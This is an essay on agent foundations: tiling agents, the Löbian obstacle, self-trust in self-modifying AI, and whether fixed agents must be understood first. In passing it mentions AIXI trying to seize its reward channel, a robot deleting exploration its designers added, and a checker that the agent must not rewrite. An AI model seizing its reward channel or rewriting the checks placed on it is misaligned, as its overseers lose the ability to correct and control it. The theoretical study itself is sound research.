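*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) posed the problem of finding an agent that approves a successor like itself. If such an agent exists, its successor can approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling more generally. A set of properties tiles if an agent with them is not motivated to change them. The paper applies the same idea to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to an AI that should let people make their own decisions. Like the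 goal-preservation theorem, tiling protects harmful goals as well as good ones.

### The Gödel machine

A natural way to establish trust is by proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

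$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep running the present program}).$$

When it finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite all of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be formalised. This means that switching now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find a different replacement later. The inequality compares one replacement with the present program, whose value includes everything it would go on to do, including any later switch.

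Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step and has 100 steps left. A patch would raise the reward to 1.2 per step immediately but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 120. If the machine waits, the searcher will find a better patch after ten steps that raises the reward to 1.5, for a total of $10 + 90 \times 1.5 = 145$. The inequality is false because 120 is less than 145, so the machine should keep searching. If the first patch kept the searcher, the machine could still adopt the better patch after ten steps, for a total of $10 \times 1.2 + 90 \times 1.5 = 147$. It could then install the first patch as soon as it proved that doing so was better than waiting.

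A Gödel machine is optimal only relative to what it can prove. It must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. This does not worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks people could not do much either without a proof that a rewrite is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against his view, since it improved itself by testing its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

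The search is also slow. It tries many programs that write proofs and gives each a share of the time proportional to its initial probability. A program with a probability of one in a million may take about a million times as long to produce its proof as it would running alone. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can later improve its own searcher.

The theorem also depends on the axioms being true, not just consistent, because consistent axioms can still prove false statements. For example, if the hardware axioms rule out flipped memory cells but a cosmic ray flips one, the proofs don't apply to the actual machine.

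Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. The machine will make any rewrite that its axioms prove is good, so to prove that the speedup helps, it has to show that what its axioms prove is true.

### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that includes basic arithmetic. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the statement within arithmetic that a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$ exists. Löb's theorem, which made the agent take the 5 in the five-and-ten problem, says that $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only if it can prove $\varphi$ itself:

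$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

One might expect a sensible theory to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, since that only expresses confidence in its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, such a theory would prove every statement, including $0 = 1$. The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. A standard technique for building self-referential statements gives a statement $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", or $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
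2. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then it proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. It can also verify its own proof of $\psi$, so it proves $\Box\psi$. Together these give a proof of $\varphi$.
3. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
4. Combining this with the assumption, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
5. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore also $\Box\psi$.
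6. From steps 4 and 5, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

### The obstacle, line by line

Suppose a mining robot has the goal $G$, "the tunnel never collapses". It takes an action only if its theory $T$ proves that the action leads to $G$. If it finds no such action, it shuts down for good, which is known to be safe. The robot wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. For each action $b$ open to the successor, let $b$ also stand for the statement "the successor takes action $b$".

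1. The successor acts only on a proof, so the parent can prove $b \to \Box(b \to G)$ for every action $b$.
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs to prove $b \to G$ for every action $b$.
3. It could get from line 1 to line 2 if it had $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$, which means "if $T$ proves that the action is safe, then it is safe".
4. The parent's own proofs are also in $T$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves line 3 only if it already proves $b \to G$.
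5. So the parent has to prove separately, for each action the successor might take, that the action is safe. It has to do the work it wanted the successor to do.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It applies even to actions that are plainly dangerous. Suppose $T$ proves that blasting the roof makes the tunnel collapse. To conclude that the successor will never blast the roof, the parent must prove that $T$ does not also prove that blasting is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that $T$ fails to prove any one statement also proves that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent $T$ of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

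### A chain of weaker theories

The parent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor does. Let $T_0$ be the original theory, and form each $T_{n+1}$ by adding to $T_n$ the axiom $\Box_{T_n}\varphi \to \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$, where $\Box_{T_n}$ means "provable in $T_n$". A robot that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because line 3 of the derivation, with $T_2$ as the successor's theory, is an axiom of $T_3$. That successor can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$, but the robot that uses $T_0$ cannot approve another that uses $T_0$.

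A designer could start with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$, so the chain need not run out soon. But each successor has to accept a weaker logic than its parent, even if its hardware is much better. For example, the robot with $T_3$ can prove that $T_2$ is consistent, which the robot with $T_2$ cannot do. An agent built this way never approves a successor that reasons as it does, so this approach does not solve the tiling problem. The count may also fall when nobody changes any code, because tomorrow's robot counts in the proof as another successor whose reasoning today's robot has to trust. Extending the numbering into the infinite ordinals allows longer chains, but every descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

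### Parametric polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism replaces the number in the chain with a symbol, $\kappa$, whose value the theory leaves open. In a simplified version, the theory $T_\kappa$ has the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \to \big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa-1)\big)$$

for every statement $\varphi$ about $\kappa$. In words, whatever the theory proves about $\kappa$ is true of the number one lower. If $\kappa = 0$, the axiom claims nothing. If the theory's proofs are correct when $\kappa$ is some number $n$, then the axiom is true when $\kappa$ is $n+1$. So an outside observer can see that it is true for every natural number.

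Now let each mining robot act only if $T_\kappa$ proves that the tunnel will stand for the next $\kappa$ steps. A parent can approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule:

1. If $\kappa = 0$, there is nothing to prove.
2. If $\kappa > 0$, the successor, which takes over at the next step, will act only if $T_\kappa$ proves that the tunnel will stand for $\kappa$ steps from then.
3. By the axiom, the tunnel will in fact stand for $\kappa - 1$ steps from then.
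4. The parent checks directly that the tunnel will stand during the present step. That makes $\kappa$ steps in all, as its own rule requires.

A reader of the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* suspected that this chain must be finite too, because some later agent would discover that $\kappa$ had been too small. The reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about $\kappa$ and can always tile.

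The method works only for suitable goals, such as "The tunnel stands for the next $\kappa$ steps", which loses exactly one step at each handover, just as the axiom does. The robot also cannot conclude that the tunnel will stand forever, although an outside observer can. If the robot could infer from a proof about $\kappa$ that the statement was true of every number, it would have the unlimited trust in its own proofs that Löb's theorem rules out.

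Agents of this kind are also "satisficers", which accept any action that provably meets the goal, even if a much better one exists. The same discussion describes "meliorisers", which improve on a fallback policy, as the next kind of agent that can provably tile. It describes a full maximiser as untenable, and the stated hope is for something in between.

### Trust with probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust its successor without being certain. As Demski and colleagues report, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Replacing "proves" with "gives a probability of at least 0.9" in the proof above shows why. Step 2 combines two statements, "$\Box\psi$" and "if $\Box\psi$, then $\varphi$". If each has a probability of 0.9, they guarantee only a probability of 0.8 for $\varphi$, which is less than the 0.9 the proof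 requires. But Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

Such an agent still needs a way to reason about its own probabilities. Suppose $X$ is the statement "the agent gives $X$ a probability below one half". As with the contrarian program, any exact prediction fails, because knowing the probability it gave $X$ would force the agent to change it. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a system that knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. It gives $X$ a probability of exactly one half but cannot tell whether that probability is below one half. Demski and colleagues consider this a way to avoid contradictions, but note that no real computer could run the system.

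### Tiling for expected-utility agents

Demski and colleagues try to prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, and present their results as mathematical sketches. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging explains this choice. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$ dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, and most decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that follows one of them therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before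 the toss so that it will pay, whereas a UDT agent pays without a rewrite.

One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume, much as Everitt and colleagues do, that self-modification affects utility only through the agent's later actions. Every self-modifying policy again has a non-modifying counterpart that does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything at the start and never has to trust a decision it has not yet made.

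UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} \mathbb{E}_p\big[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big].$$

Here $o$ is what the agent has observed, including its memories, and $p$ gives its beliefs before any observation. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It receives 10 dollars for green twice, 5 dollars for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it assigns probability $q$ to its other choice being green, green is worth $10q$ and red $5(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is below one third. It would then do better to rewrite itself.

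To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent expects its separate choices to fit together. They also let each self-modification fix only one later action in advance. The proof compares fixing that action now with leaving it open:

1. Fixing the later action is worth as much as not fixing it, on the condition that the agent would take that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of a present action and a later action.
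3. That pair is worth no more than its present action followed by "whatever later action the calculation of the best pair picks out".
4. Because the agent's choices fit together, it can replace this description with "whatever my usual rule picks out".
5. The agent knows that it follows its usual rule, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the value of an ordinary action that modifies nothing.

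The agent knows only the rule it will use to choose later, not the choice itself, so its trust is Vingean. But step 3 rests on a strong assumption. Suppose a robot must dig left or right tomorrow, and expects right to yield 0.7 and left 0.2. If it suspects that tomorrow's calculation will pick left by mistake one time in four, leaving the choice open is worth $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.575$, so it would rather commit to right today. The theorem therefore has to assume that the agent expects the later calculation to achieve the full 0.7. Demski and colleagues compare this expectation to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean constraint.

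### Logical induction

The robot's doubt about tomorrow's calculation is uncertainty about the result of a computation. Probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it normally assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, drops this assumption. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves those probabilities over time. Beliefs usually count as rational if no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is sure to take the agent's money. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with limited computation can do so easily.

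Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, which has some of the properties an agent needs to reason about itself, but they meet two difficulties when they combine it with updateless decision theory (UDT). First, UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has done little computation. Second, the agent has to consider everything it might come to believe, and a full description of those possible beliefs is far longer than any statement to which it currently assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the length problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification and some further conditions would give a tiling theorem, though still a "woefully unrealistic" one.

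*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) takes an older, proof-based approach. It argues that advances in program verification and large language models are a reason to reconsider systems that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification has to carry a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes. Löb's theorem need not prevent this if a fixed program checks the proofs, because the engineers can trust the checker on independent grounds and the system does not have to prove that it is reliable. The obstacle would return if the system could replace the checker and had to justify the replacement by the same theory.

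### Does self-trust need an axiom?

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to look for a formal justification for trusting oneself, and this is part of his case for leaving stable self-modification to later AI systems. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that people have no axiom of self-trust and trust themselves as far as they have found themselves trustworthy. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgement like the opinion of a wise colleague, as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. If it learns that it gives a probability of 49 per cent to "I give this statement less than 50 per cent", it can change its mind and believe the statement.

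On this view, an agent estimates the value of a successor as it would any other quantity. Suppose the gold robot has reviewed 200 past decisions by programs like the proposed successor and found 198 of them sound. A simple rule for learning from frequencies gives a probability of $199/202$, or about 98.5 per cent, that the next decision will be sound. Suppose the robot assigns the same probability to the successor as a whole being sound. If a sound successor is worth 7 and a faulty one is worth 0, the expected value of building it is about 6.9. Keeping the present program is worth 6, so the robot builds the successor without proving anything about its own logic.

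One reply is that the estimate is good enough for one rewrite but not for a long series. If each rewrite independently has a 98.5 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is only 86 per cent. To keep the overall risk of a billion rewrites to 1 per cent, the risk of each could be no more than about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary experience cannot give such confidence, and proof may be the only thing that can.

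Christiano answers that the relevant number of improvements is in the tens. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, by which time the improved system has made the earlier design work obsolete. Related changes also tend to fail together, so treating their risks as independent exaggerates the total risk. The older system can also monitor the new one. He thinks it unlikely that a programming error would change what a system optimises while leaving its behaviour almost unchanged. He presents these claims as judgements about how AI development will go.

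Designers might also leave out some valid pattern of reasoning. The first system would then treat that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including those of logic and arithmetic. This seems plausible for patterns that the agent can test often.

The best reply is that the agent cannot test some changes. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because at any finite time it will not have seen all the consequences. A record of 200 sound decisions may also be weak evidence about a successor that is much more capable and faces new situations. Christiano himself considers it unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and what exactly it then knows. His objection to demanding an axiom is therefore convincing,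 but it does not settle how far experience with weaker systems supports trust in stronger ones. In the discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, one participant granted that people who can build advanced AI may solve the Löb problem as a side effect of other work.

### Where the obstacle comes from

The derivation of the Löbian obstacle does not assume that the parent built the successor. If the robot were deciding whether to unlock the tunnel for an existing robot that uses the same theory, it would still need line 3 and would fail to prove it for the same reason. It would also fail if the other robot were itself the next day, with its code unchanged. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can rewrite itself without meeting the obstacle, because it calculates the consequences of each rewrite in full and does not need to rely on a later version's proofs.

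The obstacle therefore comes from the logical setting. It arises when an agent acts only on proofs, must rely on a reasoner that uses the same theory, and cannot check that reasoner's conclusions one by one. Self-modification makes this situation common and makes mistakes in it hard to undo.

Vingean reflection remains a problem when an agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, and it arises even in agents that do not modify themselves. A chess program that never changes its code may have to decide whether to think for another ten seconds. To decide, it has to estimate the quality of a move it has not yet found. AIXI never faces this question because it has unlimited computing power.

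## Whether simpler agents must be understood first

Unlike AIXI, a chess program may have to decide how long to think. Theorists who nevertheless begin with agents like AIXI often defend the choice by citing the history of chess programs.

### What chess programmers needed to know first

In 1836, Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person inside. He reasoned that a machine can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move has to follow from another, and the opponent keeps interrupting the machine's sequence. Poe came close to identifying the real obstacle, the enormous number of ways a game can continue, but he took it as proof that no machine could play chess.

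Shannon's perfect player considers every continuation. It gives each finished game a value of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and works backwards. A position is worth as much as the best position that can follow it if the player is to move, or the worst if the opponent is. Suppose the player can choose move A or B. After A, the opponent can choose between positions worth 1 and −1, so A is worth −1. After B, the opponent's choice is between 0 and 1, so B is worth 0 and the player chooses B.

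Alpha-beta pruning, one of the ideas that came between Shannon and Deep Blue, skips parts of the tree that cannot affect the choice. If the program has already calculated that B is worth 0 and finds a reply to A worth −1, it can drop A without checking the other replies. To see that this shortcut is harmless, a programmer has to know what the full search would have returned.

Unbounded analysis applies the same approach to AI safety. An unlimited machine can run every program that a limited one can, so if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. Confusion about what the problem is can be hard to notice. For example, a philosopher might want a chess program to pick the move with the highest "ideal goodness", and give this quantity a Greek letter. He could write the code that displays the board and reads the moves, using random numbers for goodness,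 and get stuck only when he reached the module that calculates it. Trying to write that module on a whiteboard would have shown him sooner that he didn't know what it should calculate.

An exact model also makes arguments easier to settle. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize its reward channel, AIXI's defenders could not reply that they had meant a different agent. An idealised model may also fit powerful systems better than weak ones. Early chess programs had quirks that came from their particular algorithms, whereas modern programs mostly seem, to a human, to just make good moves.

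A drawback of the method is that nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so mistakes that a test run would have exposed can go unnoticed for years.

### Failing at the easier problem

In an online debate about why AI safety theorists concentrate on expected-utility maximisers, one participant gave a different reason for starting with them. The participant argued that nobody knows how to align even a maximiser (make its goals match what people want), although the model leaves out much of the difficulty, including problems caused by less constrained self-modification.

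People who object that real systems are not maximisers may want to study a broader class of agents, but a broader class has fewer properties in common, so a theorist has less to reason from. If they instead prefer a different class that looks easier to align, they have to show that these agents keep their safe properties once they can examine and change themselves. The participant claimed only that no other known kind of agent is less obviously unstable than a maximiser, not that maximisers certainly pass this test. A theorist could begin with maximisers and look for similar designs that are stable and easier to align.

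Another participant worried that people give up concrete proposals because they can see how those would fail, and turn to newer ones that look better only because they are too vague for anyone to find the fault. The participant gave the example of an agent whose decisions are shaped by many context-dependent influences instead of one utility function, and asked how those influences would resolve their conflicts and what the agent would become once it could rewrite itself. An advocate of this approach accepted that these were good questions.

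The worry about vagueness is a reason to use exact models, but an exact model can describe an agent that modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues specified their self-modifying agents as precisely as anyone has specified AIXI.

### Three meanings of "first"

Someone who says that fixed agents should be understood first might be making any of three claims. The claim of logical priority is that a theory of self-modifying agents has to contain a theory of fixed ones. The claim of explanatory priority is that nobody can understand self-modifying agents without concepts developed for fixed ones. The claim of practical priority is that work on fixed agents is the quickest way to reach results about self-modifying ones. Writers on the subject do not usually separate these claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

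The logical priority of fixed agents is nearly trivial. A fixed agent is a self-modifying agent with no modifications available, so a theory of all self-modifying agents must also be right about fixed ones. Theorists can use this to check a theory, but it doesn't determine which kind of agent they should study first.

The harder-looking problem is sometimes easier. Suppose someone wants to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers always add up to a perfect square. Knowing that $1+3+5$ is a square does not by itself show that adding 7 gives another. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly $n^2$ is easier to prove, because adding the next odd number gives

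$$n^2 + (2n+1) = (n+1)^2.$$

Logical priority also matters only to someone who wants a theory of every agent. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguish such a theory from one that is good enough to build a single safe system. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the advanced AI system $x$ will act. The builder needs

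$$\exists x\, P(x), \qquad \text{whereas the predictor needs} \qquad \forall x\, P(x).$$

Someone who wants to predict how agents behave needs a theory that includes fixed agents, but someone who wants to build an agent needs only one example, which could be a self-modifying system that has little in common with AIXI.

This weakens the argument that nobody can align even a maximiser. The inference about chess works because an unlimited machine can run any program that a limited one can. The same inference would work here only if every way of keeping an alterable agent safe could also be used on an unalterable one. Suppose the gold robot's owners keep it safe by overwriting its goal whenever they notice a mistake. No event can alter a fixed-physics agent's decision rule, which rules out unwanted changes but also prevents the owners from making these corrections. They could tell the agent about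 the mistake, but whether it responds depends on the rule it already has.

The failure to align a maximiser is still evidence that the general problem is hard. Nobody knows how to write a utility function that captures what people want, and such a function would be just as useful for designing a self-modifying maximiser.

The claim that fixed agents come first in explanation has better support. The question of whether an agent will keep its goal depends on the concepts of a goal, a policy and an expected value, which theorists defined for fixed agents. The 2016 goal-preservation theorem also reuses an existence proof from the fixed case. But a theorist can use a value function without first solving every open problem about fixed agents, such as AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal machine.

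Researchers can also study self-modification without starting from a fixed agent. Demski and colleagues describe a whole agent architecture abstractly and ask whether the agent would keep it. Their formalism does not explicitly represent time or causality, so if a modification can affect only what comes later, the decision problem has to specify this. They simplify as heavily as AIXI theorists do, but they keep self-modification and leave out other things.

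Practical priority depends on how much would carry over. Suppose the general problem would take ten years by itself. The simple problem takes two years, and with probability $p$ its solution cuts the remaining work to five. Starting with the simple problem then takes an expected

$$2 + 5p + 10(1-p) = 12 - 5p$$

years, which is less than ten if $p$ is greater than 0.4. Nobody knows the real numbers. In chess, the solution carried over very well, and a champion-level program still took 47 years. For self-modifying agents the record is mixed. The fixed model led to the goal-preservation theorem, but that theorem fails for agents whose choices are slightly suboptimal, and an agent that can compute every consequence never meets the Löbian obstacle.

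### Simplifying the problem away

A simple model helps only if it still contains the part of the problem that was confusing. Suppose a theorist wants to understand how an agent can trust its successor, and assumes that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. This assumption removes the trust problem and also rules out the case of interest, in which the successor is more capable than the agent.

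The remedy is to identify what the easy solution got wrong and add a requirement that rules it out. In this case, the requirement was Vingean reflection. Theorists then tried agents with unlimited time to search for proofs, and encountered the Löbian obstacle. These agents are still very unrealistic, but the model kept at least part of the difficulty.

Advocates of this work compare it to working out how an orbit is possible by imagining a cannonball fired around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. The work is probably their best example of unbounded analysis in AI safety, but it doesn't start with fixed agents, because the theorists idealised computing power and kept the successor agent in the model.

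TsviBT, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, thinks the field has misunderstood reflective stability by treating it as a question about guarantees, optimality or ideal agency. According to TsviBT, a highly capable mind's source of knowledge involves deep change. If so, a model that holds the agent's way of thinking fixed may leave out what makes the agent capable. AIXI, an apparent counterexample, can learn without ever changing its policy because it starts with every computable hypothesis. A limited agent cannot hold all of them, so it has to form new concepts as it learns. Removing the limit on computing power therefore removes much of the need for change, and a theorist who assumes both unlimited computing power and a fixed way of thinking may not notice what the second assumption leaves out.

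Another participant in the debate about maximisers objected that classical expected-utility theory describes physically impossible agents. It treats their calculations as free of side effects, although real computation uses energy and gives off heat. For example, a robot in a cold store might improve its delivery plan by 0.1 by thinking longer, but warm the store enough to spoil goods worth 0.2. The classical calculation counts only the gain. A designer can easily correct this case by treating thinking as an action and counting the harm it does, but doing so for every effect that a machine's operation might have on the machine itself is much harder.

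### A term that nobody can compute

A theorist can seem to include those effects by adding one symbol to the standard value function:

$$Q(ha) = Q_{\text{fixed}}(ha) + R(ha).$$

$Q_{\text{fixed}}$ is the value of the action if nothing can alter the agent. The residual term $R$ is the expected utility of the ways the action might change the agent's processing or destroy its hardware. The equation is true by definition, because $R$ is defined as the difference between the action's total value and $Q_{\text{fixed}}$.

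For the trading program that may hold its share overnight, $Q_{\text{fixed}}$ is 0.72. If a fault with probability $q$ would stop it from ever selling, then $R = -0.72q$. We can calculate $R$ here because somebody has supplied $q$ and described what the fault does. But for a robot that has never seen an anvil fall on a machine like itself, nobody has a general rule for finding $R$, even with unlimited computing power. In that case $R$, like the "ideal goodness" of a chess move, stands for something we don't have a theory of, and a formula that includes it can look complete when it isn't.

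Theorists can sometimes prove results without computing such a term. Orseau and Ring, for example, showed that no reward-maximising agent is best in every environment that contains its code, without specifying the probabilities of what an agent will become. But a designer who wants to know whether a particular robot will drop the anvil needs to compute the term, or at least bound it.

### Whether the limit is informative

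The strongest challenge to unbounded analysis in that debate came from a participant who relied on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience and physics which holds, roughly, that a system that persists behaves as if it were keeping its sensory surprises low. On this participant's view, a self-modifying agent first becomes generally intelligent, then becomes very good at securing whatever helps it survive, and then learns to predict its environment perfectly, until it is so closely correlated with its environment that an outside observer cannot tell the two apart. If that is the limit of agency, then on this view it is uninteresting, and studying it will not help anyone understand the dangerous agents that come earlier.

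The defender of maximisers asked whether this meant that every agent eventually turns itself into something like a rock, but got no answer. The claim about where agents end up is speculative, but the worry about limits does not depend on it, because the worst-case result for agents with slightly suboptimal choices is already an example. Such an agent loses nothing if its error is exactly zero, but with any larger error it can eventually lose everything. The behaviour of a perfect agent is therefore useful for predicting the next few steps of a nearly perfect one, but not its distant future. A theorist has to check separately whether each property of an ideal agent survives small departures from the ideal.

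A theory can also be useful without being general. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends the principle against the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, but calls active inference "already doomed as a general theory of agency" on the grounds that it cannot handle how inference and decisions depend on context. The post compares this to the fate of Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful. The comparison also shows that a theory can come first logically without coming first in explanation. Relativity contains Newtonian mechanics as a limiting case, but physicists discovered Newtonian mechanics first, and students still learn it first.

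Theorists may also have picked the wrong simple agent by starting with utility maximisers. The usual argument for maximisers is that other agents can be led through a series of trades that is sure to leave them worse off. Suppose an agent has no settled preference between gold and silver and will swap either for the other, but prefers ten gold coins to nine. It could swap ten gold coins for some silver, then swap the silver for nine gold coins. The agent can prevent this without a utility function if it follows the rule "refuse any trade that, together with my earlier trades, leaves me with less of the same thing". The agent's choices then depend on its past trades, but the rule itself stays the same, so it is still a fixed policy.

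Another participant argued that self-modification may lead agents away from utility functions. In counterfactual mugging, an agent is asked to pay 10 dollars if a coin lands heads, and it receives 100 dollars on tails if it would have paid on heads. An agent that can rewrite itself before the toss becomes one that pays, so after heads it still cares about the tails outcome that the coin has ruled out. The standard arguments for utility functions assume that agents stop caring about such outcomes. In particular, they assume independence, meaning that if an agent prefers N to P, it also prefers a coin toss between N and M to a coin toss between P and M.

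The agent that pays prefers keeping 10 dollars to paying, yet it chooses the gamble that includes paying. This does not violate independence, because refusing on heads also changes what happens on tails, so the two gambles do not share the same M. Paying gives −10 on heads and 100 on tails, while refusing gives 0 either way, so an expected-utility maximiser that chooses between whole policies pays. The participant agreed that updateless decision theory usually takes this form, and claimed only that nobody has a good argument why an agent of this kind must satisfy independence. On this view, a rational agent can have a utility function but doesn't need one.

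If that is right, results about expected-utility maximisers might not describe what self-modifying agents become. The influence of the simple model would also be hard to undo. One participant complained that people will agree that exhaustive search, for instance, is a poor idealisation of a real mind, but keep the beliefs about AI they formed by imagining exhaustive search.

### An agent with full access to itself

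The defender of maximisers also suggested that self-modification can make an agent easier to understand. They thought it is in some ways easier to work out what a highly capable system that can read and rewrite all of itself will look like than what the first system that barely counts as generally intelligent will look like. They thought the same about questions of how to align the highly capable system.

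A plausible reason for this is that the first such system will have features that depend on how its makers happened to build it, and a system with full access to itself can remove the features that get in the way of its goals. For example, the gold robot had a reason to delete the random exploration that its designers had added. An observer has to know the exploration rule to predict the robot before this change, but afterwards may need to know only the goal and the mine.

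On this view, a fixed maximiser can model an agent that has finished modifying itself. The agent could still edit its decision rule but has no further reason to. This would explain how the same participant could recommend starting with maximisers and still regard self-modification as central. It would also be a better reason to study the simple model than convenience.

The argument holds only if the agent's edits are good. An agent that makes small mistakes could remove one quirk and add another, and the losses of imperfect agents can compound, so the process may end badly. No one has shown that it ends at all. The easier question may also be less urgent, because designers will encounter the first capable systems before any that have finished improving themselves.

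### Models and blueprints

How much a simple theory has to explain depends on what people want to do with it. *Modeling versus Implementation* separates theorists such as Wyeth, who use abstract agents to model what a superintelligent system might do, from those who hope to turn their theory into code. Wyeth puts Abram Demski, who wants to implement a version of updateless decision theory, in the second group. A commenter saw the difference as a matter of degree and proposed a scale:

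1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm in their AI, and perhaps verify the code itself.
2. They prove or conjecture theorems about an algorithm that would be feasible but uncompetitive. The real code is conceptually close to it, and they have good arguments that the differences do not affect safety.
3. The theory inspired the real system, but heuristics do much of the work. DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions, is related in this way to Q-learning, the simpler method behind it.
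4. The theory describes something like AIXI, which nobody could run and which has little direct resemblance to the real system. There is still some reason to expect similar behaviour.

The commenter added that, besides position on the scale, it matters how strong the evidence for the theorems is and whether their assumptions are justified and keep the core of the problem. For safety, the commenter wanted to be as close to the first step as possible. Someone replied that anything better than the third or fourth step was unrealistic.

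Most results about fixed agents are at the fourth step. They can still expose a flaw in a plan or show theorists whether they are heading in the right direction, but a positive guarantee has to come from nearer the top of the scale. Theorems there are about the real system's code, so if the system can rewrite that code, theorists have to account for self-modification.

The commenter also described a way to include heuristics without giving up the guarantee. Suppose a warehouse robot plans its routes with a neural network that nobody understands. With each route, the network must supply a certificate that the robot will stay within its load limit. A small program checks the certificate, and the robot stays where it is if the check fails, so it never exceeds the limit whatever the network proposes. The engineers need to understand the checker but not the network. In this case, a simple, fixed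 component does need to be understood first in practice, provided that nothing lets the robot rewrite the checker.

Wyeth believed that MIRI had intended to build agents with transparent workings based on Bayesian decision theory. David Manheim disagreed in the comments. He said MIRI's researchers hoped to build reliable agents eventually, much as a high-school physics student might hope to build rockets one day, but their immediate aim was to find out what they did not know. By his account, progress was slow and everyone was so wrong about the basics that, as systems based on language models developed, the researchers stopped expecting to finish in time and largely gave up this work.

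Manheim's paper with Issa Rice examines the case for this research programme, known as highly reliable agent designs. The programme studies dilemmas in which the traditional models of agents break down, and tries to extend those models to agents that are part of their environment. Rice and Manheim found that its supporters and critics were often discussing different arguments, and identified four:

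| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Better understanding of some topics that matter for safety | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research also reduces confusion, and an imprecise theory may not be enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced agent from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
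| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same, for a more demanding target |

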